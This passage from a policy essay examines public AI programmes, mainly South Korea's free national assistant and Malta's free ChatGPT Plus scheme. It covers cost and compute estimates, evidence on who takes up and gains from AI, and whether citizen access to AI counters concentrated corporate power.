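That comes to about 4,800 won a year for each resident, or a little over $3 at an assumed 1,450 won to the dollar. The cost per user will be higher, since not everyone will use the service. Each consortium aims for 5 million monthly users by the end of 2026. If they all succeed and nobody uses two services, they will reach 15 million people at about 16,700 won each. SK Telecom hopes to have 10 million users in 2027, and KT says its system can handle up to 20 million.

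With 2,000 chips, there would be one for every 26,000 residents, or one for every 7,500 of the 15 million users. Whether this is enough depends on how fast each chip can write. The speed varies a great deal with the size of the model and the number of requests that the chip handles at once. At an assumed 5,000 tokens a second, the calculation is:

2,000 chips × 5,000 tokens × 86,400 seconds = 864 billion tokens a day

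That is 57,600 tokens a day for each of 15 million users. The next table shows how this allowance changes with the speed and the number of users.

| Tokens per chip per second | Daily tokens each for 15 million users | Daily tokens each for 52 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11,500 | 3,300 |
| 5,000 | 57,600 | 16,600 |
| 10,000 | 115,200 | 33,200 |

These are maximum figures that assume the chips run at full speed day and night. Much of the capacity would go unused at night while people sleep, and everyone's share would be smaller in a busy evening hour. But many monthly users won't open the app every day, which leaves more for the rest.

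An allowance of 57,600 tokens is plenty for ordinary conversation. A conversation with ten 500-token answers uses 5,000 tokens, less than a tenth of the allowance. Even if each chip produced only 1,000 tokens a second, 15 million people could each have such a conversation every day.

A coding agent needs much more computing power than a chatbot. Suppose it takes 200 steps in a working day, and at each step it writes 500 tokens and rereads 50,000 tokens of code and notes. In a day it writes 100,000 tokens and reads 10 million. Even if reading took no computing power, the 2,000 chips could support only about 8.6 million such agents. The budget that could give most of the country a chatbot therefore couldn't give everyone an agent that does a day's work.

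Providing such an agent to everyone would be expensive but conceivable. The planned rent is about 85 million won per chip per year. Writing 100,000 tokens a day for each of 52 million people would take about 12,000 chips and cost about 1 trillion won a year. If rereading a token costs a hundredth as much as writing one, the bill doubles to 2 trillion. If everyone also works during the same eight hours, it triples to about 6 trillion won, or nearly 120,000 won per resident. These estimates assume that a model fast enough to write 5,000 tokens a second per chip is also good enough to do the work, and that Nvidia has enough chips to sell.

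The promise of unlimited free use will be hard to keep if people start using the public service as an agent. A consortium can send simple questions to small, fast models, make heavy users wait, or class the most demanding functions as "specialised" and charge for them. The last option is the most tempting because the rules already allow it. South Koreans might then have a free chatbot but have to pay for the tools with the most economic value.

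Buying everyone a commercial subscription at list price would cost about 20 times the budget for 2027. ClickUp's *The best TypingMind alternatives for chat and LLM workspaces* lists ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month, or $240 a year, which would come to $3.6 billion for 15 million people. A government would negotiate a discount, but it would need about 95% off to match the planned spending.

The comparison makes the public service look cheaper than it is, because a subscription also helps pay for training the model, which South Korea funds separately. Yoon (2026), in *A closer look at the Korean government's 'free for everyone' AI*, puts the government project to develop Korean models at 530 billion won, more than twice the 2027 budget for AI for All. The companies also spend their own money. A fair comparison with private prices would add a share of both to the cost of AI for All.

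The whole 2027 budget is about $170 million, just over a third of the estimated $480 million xAI spent training Grok 4. Narechania and Sitaraman estimated that offering ChatGPT to every Bing user in 2023 would have required about 160,000 chips. The B200 is much faster than the chips in that estimate, but the comparison shows that South Korea is paying to distribute AI, not to compete with the leading companies in developing it.

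### Vouchers instead of a free service

Two weeks before the launch, Lee and his minister, Bae, still disagreed in public about whether the service should be free. Bae presented free access as its first advantage. Lee replied that he opposed it, because people undervalue free things and companies with guaranteed support have no reason to work hard. Choi (2026), in *Lee 'opposed to free'*, describes two ways of charging people without leaving them worse off. They could pay a subscription and get the money back in local currency, a kind of voucher for nearby shops. Or the government could give them coupons for AI and let companies compete for their custom.

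Refunds would make the value of the service visible but do little for competition. They might also put off the people the programme most wants to reach, because they would have to find the money first and then claim it back.

Giving each person one coupon could change how the companies behave. Under the present plan, the ministry will review each consortium's usage in about March 2027 and probably give more money for computing to the ones people use most. This gives companies a reason to attract users, but also to encourage long conversations and wordy answers. With coupons, a company would still have to attract and keep users, but it would gain nothing from making conversations or answers longer.

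The 2027 budget for Lee's plan, spread over the whole population, would give each person a coupon worth 400 won a month, about a seventieth of the price of ChatGPT Plus. To pay for a good assistant, the government would have to spend much more or give coupons only to people who ask for them. It would also have to decide which companies could accept the coupons. If only the three consortia could accept them, the coupons would shut out smaller suppliers and might let the three raise their prices, as Jiménez-Hernández and Seira's milk model predicts for vouchers limited to certain brands. Letting all companies accept them would increase competition, but much of the money might go to OpenAI and Google, which would defeat Lee's purpose.

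He also proposed a "data dividend", which would pay frequent users for the data that helps improve the service. Bae similarly suggested loyalty points for people who share records of what they do. A payment would acknowledge the value of users' questions, which Tan and colleagues also stress. But if it depends on how many questions people ask, some people will submit meaningless ones to earn it, and these would make poor training data. Poorer people would also have the strongest reason to give up their privacy.

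A small Korean company can't undercut a free service, but it could compete for coupons spent at a visible price, if the rules let it. The design therefore affects how much private investment the programme displaces, as well as how carefully people choose.

### What a public team can build

South Korea pays companies to supply the AI, whereas Switzerland chose to build a model in public institutions. The model's technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), lists a core team of 17 people from two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich. The team's advisers include staff of the national supercomputing centre and lawyers from the firm Vischer.

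The lawyers were there because the team had the unusual aim of following the rules on data from the beginning. The team used only openly available text and left out web pages whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect them, even if it already had copies from before the request. It also trained the model to be less likely to repeat long passages word for word. Following the data rules reduces the amount of good text available, which is one reason it may be hard for a public model to match private ones.

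Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. It learned from about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, and roughly 40% of the text was not in English. A common rule of thumb says that training takes six calculations for each parameter and each token:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

Assuming each chip performs 900 trillion calculations a second, South Korea's 2,000 chips could train a model of this size in about six weeks. A government with enough chips to serve millions of people could therefore train one from time to time. The difficult parts are the data, the experiments before the main run, and the further training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant.

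Even Sanders and Schneier don't claim that Apertus matches the best private models. Apertus shows that public institutions can train a large model while following stricter rules than most companies do, but not that they can produce one most people would prefer to use.

### Whether a government can keep up

Glenn Lockwood, the critic of Sitaraman and Pascal's paper and a former contractor on government supercomputers, makes the most detailed case against a government's chances of supplying a good enough system. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, he calls matching the leading companies' models "not tractable, full stop".

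His main objection is about staff. To compete with AI companies, he writes, the government would have to pay some engineers more than the president earns. He thinks money alone wouldn't attract ambitious people, who also want a clear mission and hardworking colleagues. In his experience, government decisions require consensus and managers can do little about poor performers. He ridicules Sitaraman and Pascal's hope that "mission-driven" experts would work for less.

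He also doubts that a government can run its machines reliably. When Congress fails to pass a budget, work can stop for days or weeks. A private company would lose a huge amount of money if its data centre stood idle for that long, and its shareholders wouldn't tolerate it. He would like to see a government laboratory finish training a trillion-parameter model, instead of running a few steps and publishing a paper about it.

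Apertus suggests that public projects can recruit capable people even though AI companies pay more, because universities offer interesting problems and the freedom to publish. But a university project can produce a good model more easily than it can support millions of users for years. Research teams change as students graduate, while a national service needs engineers who stay and can repair it at any hour.

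South Korea avoids most of Lockwood's difficulties by relying on private companies. Their engineers build the service, so the ministry doesn't have to hire its own. Only five months separated the tender from the planned launch, though an official admitted that the timetable was tight. The consortia can also replace an outdated model without rebuilding everything else. Lockwood recommends such partnerships, citing the contractors who run America's national laboratories. The drawback is that the companies, not the state, acquire most of the knowledge.

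His argument is therefore strong against a public frontier model, such as the one Ezra Klein wants, and much weaker against a public service that runs open-weight models. Such a service still needs engineers to choose, test and run the models, but far fewer than a company trying to build the best model in the world.

Sanders and Schneier would reply that a public model needs only to be good enough to set a baseline. How good that is depends on the job. An assistant that explains a tax form correctly and submits it may be more useful to most people than one that solves harder mathematical problems. South Korea's assistant might soon be good enough for such jobs, because they depend more on its connection to public services than on its reasoning. A programmer would judge it by whether it could finish a difficult task, and would probably still pay for a foreign assistant.

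Companies keep improving their free assistants, so a government also has to budget for replacing its model regularly, as it does for army equipment. But a model's useful life is closer to one year than to twenty.

People who worry about extreme concentration of power need a higher standard, because their argument requires citizens to have AI comparable to the best systems in both quantity and quality. Governments could spend more to narrow the gap in quantity, since even an agent for every resident might cost less per person than a commercial subscription. The gap in quality is harder to close with money, because a few companies own the strongest models and decide whom to supply.

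## Who would use it, and whether use gives people power

The argument for public AI based on extreme concentration of power depends on people who now lack AI taking it up and using it to watch the powerful, bargain with them or compete against them. Even if a government builds a good assistant, few people may use it, or they may use it mainly for everyday tasks such as finding recipes. The best evidence on take-up so far comes from Malta. The evidence on power is less direct and comes mostly from workplace experiments and records of what people ask chatbots.

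### Malta's offer

On 16 May 2026 Malta's government and OpenAI announced that every Maltese citizen could have ChatGPT Plus free for a year. Residents also qualify. People must first finish an AI course that the University of Malta developed (OpenAI, 2026). The Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA), a public body, distributes the subscriptions.

Anyone aged 14 or over with an electronic identity account can enrol online in MDIA's *AI for All (AI għal Kulħadd)* course. It takes about two hours and covers the basics of AI and its use in everyday life and learning. The Government of Malta (2026) offers people who finish a choice between Microsoft 365 Personal, which includes the Copilot assistant, and one other product.

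Malta already had many AI users before the scheme. GovInsider's *Malta gave every citizen AI. Now what?* puts the share at 46.5% of the population, behind only Denmark and Estonia in the EU. Kenneth Brincat, who heads the MDIA, told GovInsider that he wants people to understand AI and use it responsibly, and that adoption was never the goal. The subscription is an incentive to finish the course.

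The scheme started fast, with about 6,000 people completing the course within 48 hours according to BusinessNow.mt, although GovInsider says they had only signed up. The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026) reports that more than 29,000 had started and 15,839 had finished by 9 July. On 3 November the economy minister, Silvio Schembri, told parliament that about 50,000 people had applied and about 32,000 had finished, according to Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*.

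Malta has about 574,250 residents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is offering ChatGPT Plus to citizens of Malta for a year*. After five and a half months, the number of people who had earned a subscription equaled 5.6% of the population. Completions fell from about 2,300 a week in the first seven weeks to about 1,000 a week afterwards.

The totals that Schembri gave parliament don't show participants' ages, education or previous use of AI. But if 46.5% of residents already used AI, roughly 300,000 did not, and even if everyone who finished the course came from that group, the scheme would have reached only about one in ten of them. The true share is probably much lower, because regular users had the strongest reason to take two hours of lessons for a year's subscription.

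Older people are the hardest to reach. Malta Daily's *Malta Sees High Internet Usage and Growing Adoption of AI In 2025* reports that 76.4% of Maltese aged 16 to 24 used generative AI, against 12.5% of those aged 65 to 74. Before the national launch, the MDIA trained elderly volunteers to hold sessions in their own parishes, where they sat with people at their laptops and took them through the course. Brincat said uptake was very good and more parishes wanted to join. This help is slow and needs many trainers, but it reaches people whom a free subscription alone would not.

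The government had not decided whether to pay for a second year. If it doesn't, people who have come to rely on ChatGPT Plus will have to pay for it themselves, go back to the free version or switch to another service. Schembri refused to publish the agreement with OpenAI because it contains commercially sensitive information, so outsiders can't check what the government pays or what happens when the year ends.

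### Why other people don't use AI

Governments that offer free access assume that cost keeps people away. European surveys suggest that it is a minor obstacle. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) found that a third of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU had used generative AI in the three months before they answered the 2025 survey, with large differences by age and education:

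| Group | Share who had used generative AI |
|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 64% |
| Aged 65–74 | 7% |
| High level of formal education | 49% |
| Medium level of formal education | 26% |
| Little or no formal education | 22% |

Among people who had not used it, 64% said their main reason was that they felt no need to. Another 14% weren't sure how to use the tools, 9% didn't know about them and 7% worried about privacy or security. The reasons Eurostat reports don't include price, which is unsurprising because the leading companies offer a free basic version.

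People may have several reasons for not using AI. Spain's statistics office, INE, let non-users name more than one: 67.1% said AI was not necessary, 43.8% were worried about privacy or security, 43.4% didn't know how to use it and 24.7% didn't know it existed. Someone who sees no need for a chatbot may therefore also distrust it, and would have to overcome both objections before accepting a free government account.

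"No need" is also an ambiguous answer. A retired carpenter may have considered what a chatbot could do for him and decided not to use one, or he may never have heard that it could help him challenge an electricity bill. A course like Malta's would change his mind only in the second case.

These surveys measure whether people use AI at all, so they don't show how many people use a free version and would like a better one but can't afford it. Price does matter for those people, and Malta's scheme probably helped them more than it helped non-users.

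Some of the gap is closing without state help. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people over 35 sent a larger share of ChatGPT messages than a year earlier in nearly every country, with increases of more than ten percentage points in France and Czechia. The analysis covers only people who told OpenAI their age, and the increase could come from existing users writing more.

Pressian reports that at a cabinet meeting on 1 December, South Korea's President Lee asked why anyone who already used AI would switch to the public service when their existing one was more convenient. Bae, his science minister, replied that the public service would detect users' locations automatically and let them deal with tax, resident registration and applications for government schemes in one place. At present, people have to find each ministry's service separately.

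Those are good reasons to try the public assistant, but not to give up ChatGPT. A student could use the public assistant for her registration papers and ChatGPT for her essays. The connection to public services may matter more to people who use no AI. A pensioner who sees no need for a chatbot may still want to hear that she qualifies for a benefit, and Bae wants the service to eventually tell people about such things before they ask.

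Late starters may also get less from AI at first. In a study of more than a million conversations, Anthropic (2026) found that experienced users of Claude attempted more valuable tasks and got successful answers more often. Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude for at least six months had a 10% higher success rate, and that the type of task, the country and the model don't explain the gap. Practice may explain it, but selection may too, because people who get poor answers in their first weeks tend to stop using Claude.

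### Who gains from the same assistant

Giving everyone the same assistant would not benefit them all equally. In an early experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, Otis and colleagues tested an AI assistant that offered business advice. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) reports that owners whose businesses had been doing better than the median raised their revenue and profit by more than 15%, while those who had been doing worse lost nearly 10%.

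The difference in results seems to come from which advice the owners followed. Stronger owners were more likely to make changes that suited their business, while weaker ones more often took generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or buying more advertising, even where these made little sense. This explanation comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is less certain than the difference itself. Newer models may give better advice than the one in the experiment.

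In other trials, the weakest users gained most. *Verified, not generated* (2026) reviews both kinds of trial and suggests that AI narrowed gaps where it supplied expertise that weaker users lacked or performed a task it was reliably good at, but widened them or did harm where users had to judge for themselves which answers to accept.

| Task | Who gained from AI |
|---|---|
| Customer support | Novices gained most from an assistant trained on the conversations of successful colleagues |
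| Online sales | Inexperienced agents gained nearly six times as much as experienced ones |
| Professional writing | Less able writers gained most |
| Business consulting, on a task beyond the model's ability | Consultants with AI were less likely to get the right answer than those without it |
| Running a small business in Kenya | Stronger owners gained and weaker owners lost |

Two more experiments broadly fit this explanation. At the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, an AI assistant suggested diagnoses and solutions to customer-service staff. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found that the slowest and weakest staff became faster and gave better service, while the best staff gave worse service. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), people taught themselves a technical subject with or without AI. AI helped on average, but people who were good at working with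 it gained a great deal, while others gained little or did worse. Giving people concept maps to guide their study reduced these differences.

A public assistant that takes people through a benefit claim in fixed steps, using checked official information, should help weaker users most. A general chatbot that leaves them to judge its advice could widen the gap between them and everyone else. But the fixed-step design also gives the operator more control. An assistant that guides every claimant along the same official route may never mention that the route is wrong, or that a claimant could take the agency to court.

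All these trials measured productivity, income or learning, not power. A support agent who answers more customers may earn no more, and her employer may hire fewer people. Competition with large companies is a closer test of power. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) examined product launches before and after ChatGPT became available. More people started businesses alone, and they tried more unusual ideas, but many of the new ventures took little commitment and didn't last. Teams used AI to improve the quality of their products and kept their lead among the best products. AI made it easier to enter a market, which has some value, but it didn't make it much easier for one person to overtake an organisation.

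AI can let people take part in work they would otherwise have left to specialists. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), an interview study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, describes a contracts and supplies partner who helped write a joint proposal in a field they barely knew, and felt they had contributed more than many experienced people did. But a trainer in the power sector warned against using AI outside one's own expertise. A sales manager would let ChatGPT draft an email but not see the monthly sales figures. Withholding the figures protects the business, but it also gives the AI less information for tailoring its advice.

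### What people ask for

The largest studies of people's conversations with AI show mostly ordinary help, which suggests that people don't mainly use it to challenge companies and officials. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* summarises OpenAI's data for June 2025, when practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice, made up 29% of messages. Searching for information had grown from 14% to 24%, and writing had fallen from 36% to 24%. Only 4.2% of messages concerned programming. By then 73% of conversations had nothing to do with work, up from about 50% a year earlier, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*.

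Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, checked this picture by paying 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their complete ChatGPT histories, a total of 202,590 conversations. Personal use made up 55–64% of conversations in each country, and coursework was about as common as work. Indians and Brazilians often asked about health, Pakistanis wanted translation between Urdu and English, and Nigerians asked about current affairs. The participants all do paid tasks online, and two-thirds were men, so the figures don't describe whole countries.

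Over three years, the share of conversations in which people gave ChatGPT a task did not grow, while the share in which they expressed feelings or opinions rose from a few percent to about a fifth or more in every country. The main figure in OpenAI's *From asking to doing* compares use at work with use elsewhere, rather than change over time as the title suggests. People are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something at work as outside it. OpenAI's data also leave out company accounts and its coding tool, Codex, so they probably understate business and technical use, as OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) acknowledges.

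Ordinary use may still give people power. A tenant fighting an eviction might ask a question about rent, which researchers would class as practical guidance because their categories describe the kind of help people wanted, not what they did with it. Still, the pattern fits a useful household tool better than a counterweight to large organisations. The tasks that might help build a counterweight, such as writing software or handing long jobs to an agent, are a small or static share of what individuals do with ChatGPT.

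### What an organisation has that a citizen lacks

A company can use far more AI than a citizen. Anthropic reported running about 30,000 agents at a time in September 2026. If each ran for 24 hours at the rate assumed earlier for a coding agent, it would write about 300,000 tokens, and together they would write about 9 billion. That is as much as 1.8 million citizens would receive if each got ten long answers a day.

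Citizens as a group could easily exceed this. If the South Korean service attracts 15 million users and each has one such conversation daily, it will write 75 billion tokens a day, more than eight times as many. But the citizens lack a common purpose. The company can give all its agents parts of the same job, combine the results and act on them by the evening, while the citizens' assistants work on 15 million separate problems.

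An organisation also has data, lawyers and money that make its AI more useful. A landlord with 10,000 flats knows what every tenant pays, which of them complain and how similar disputes ended, while a tenant knows about her own flat. The landlord's lawyers can check what the AI drafts, and the landlord can afford to keep a case going for two years. In many legal systems the tenant can sue only over harm she has suffered herself, so even if her assistant finds a pattern across the building, she may have no right to sue over it.

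A free AI assistant can help a tenant facing eviction a great deal if the law is on her side. Suppose her landlord gave her too little notice, and a court must throw out the eviction if she points this out in time. Her assistant needs to find the rule and draft one letter, and the landlord can't change the result even with thousands of AI agents. More AI capacity matters in contests with no fixed standard, such as bidding for a flat, winning customers or persuading a legislature. Giving everyone an assistant may leave each person no better off in these contests, because her rivals get the same help.

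Large numbers of small claims can also put pressure on an organisation. A landlord who sends out 500 weak eviction notices because tenants rarely reply would have to stop if most of them replied. But the landlord can use AI to answer the replies, and a court or benefits office that receives ten times as many claims may take longer to decide every case. Citizens would then gain only if these institutions had enough staff to keep up.

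Universal access to AI can help people obtain what rules already entitle them to. It does much less to help them change the rules or match an organisation in an open contest. The argument that public AI would counter corporate concentration depends mainly on these last two abilities.

### Access for those who can check power

Supporters of wide access can reply that journalists, unions, courts and small companies check the powerful more than isolated citizens ever did. These groups already have some of what an individual lacks. A newspaper that receives 200,000 leaked documents could use agents to read them all, and its reporters know how to verify a claim before they print it. The trials suggest that who gains from AI depends heavily on this ability to judge its answers.

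A union can collect payslips from thousands of members and find that an employer underpays one group. It can then negotiate for all of them, and in some countries sue on their behalf. Small companies put pressure on large ones by taking their customers. The Kenyan results suggest that many small companies would also need an adviser who knows their trade, since a struggling shopkeeper who uses a general chatbot may follow bad advice.

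Courts have the most formal power, because they can order a company or a minister to stop, but they can only act on cases that others bring. They would use AI mostly to handle more claims without long delays. A court should not have to rely on a system that a ministry controls, because the government is often a party to the case.

Unlike Malta's or South Korea's, a programme for these users would offer agents for long jobs as well as a chatbot. Its cost could be modest because far fewer people would use it. On the earlier assumptions about speed and the computing needed to reread text, one of South Korea's rented chips could run about 720 coding agents at once during an eight-hour day. A hundred chips could give 1,000 organisations 72 agents each. They would cost about 8.5 billion won ($6 million) a year, around 3% of the planned 2027 budget for AI for All.

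Computing power would be the easy part. The programme would also need to provide:

- engineers and lawyers whom several small newspapers or union branches could share, since most can't afford their own;
- storage that neither the government nor the AI company can search, because an investigation is worthless if its target can read the questions;
- a choice of models, so that nobody has to investigate a company with that company's own product;
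- a legal right to the records that the agents are supposed to read.

The last item may matter most. A Maltese journalist with free ChatGPT Plus can't use it to examine the deal that paid for it, because the contract is secret. Darren Carabott, the opposition politician who asked for the contract to be published, may read it only in confidence. At the South Korean cabinet meeting, Lee complained that people must pay to look up property records online and can't use AI to compile statistics from them. He told officials to look into opening the records and suggested the government could cover any shortfall in the courts' budget. Opening the records would cost little and help a tenants' association as much as a newspaper.

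Public support can also weaken a watchdog. A newspaper that depends on the state for its computing power has a reason to avoid criticising ministers, and a minister who chooses the recipients can leave out critics. Letting an independent body with several years of guaranteed funding choose them would reduce this danger, as it would for tiered access. The body would still have to decide who counts as a journalist, and a narrow definition would favour large, established newspapers over a local blogger who attends every council meeting.

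Such a programme would not replace access for everyone. Investigations often begin with one person who notices that something is wrong. A free assistant may help someone whose claim was rejected recognise that the rejection was unlawful and decide whom to tell. In a town with no newspaper or union, it may be the only help she has. But if the main aim is to check concentrated power, giving an extra million won to a group that can investigate, sue or strike would probably do more than spending it on a slightly larger chat allowance for the whole country.

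Governments could test whether using AI gives people power. If more groups qualify than a programme can equip, the government could choose among them by lottery and, after a year, compare the groups that were chosen with those that weren't. The useful measures would be unlawful decisions reversed, wages recovered, contracts reopened and customers won from larger competitors. Malta counts course certificates and South Korea plans to count active users, but neither number measures whether anyone has gained power.
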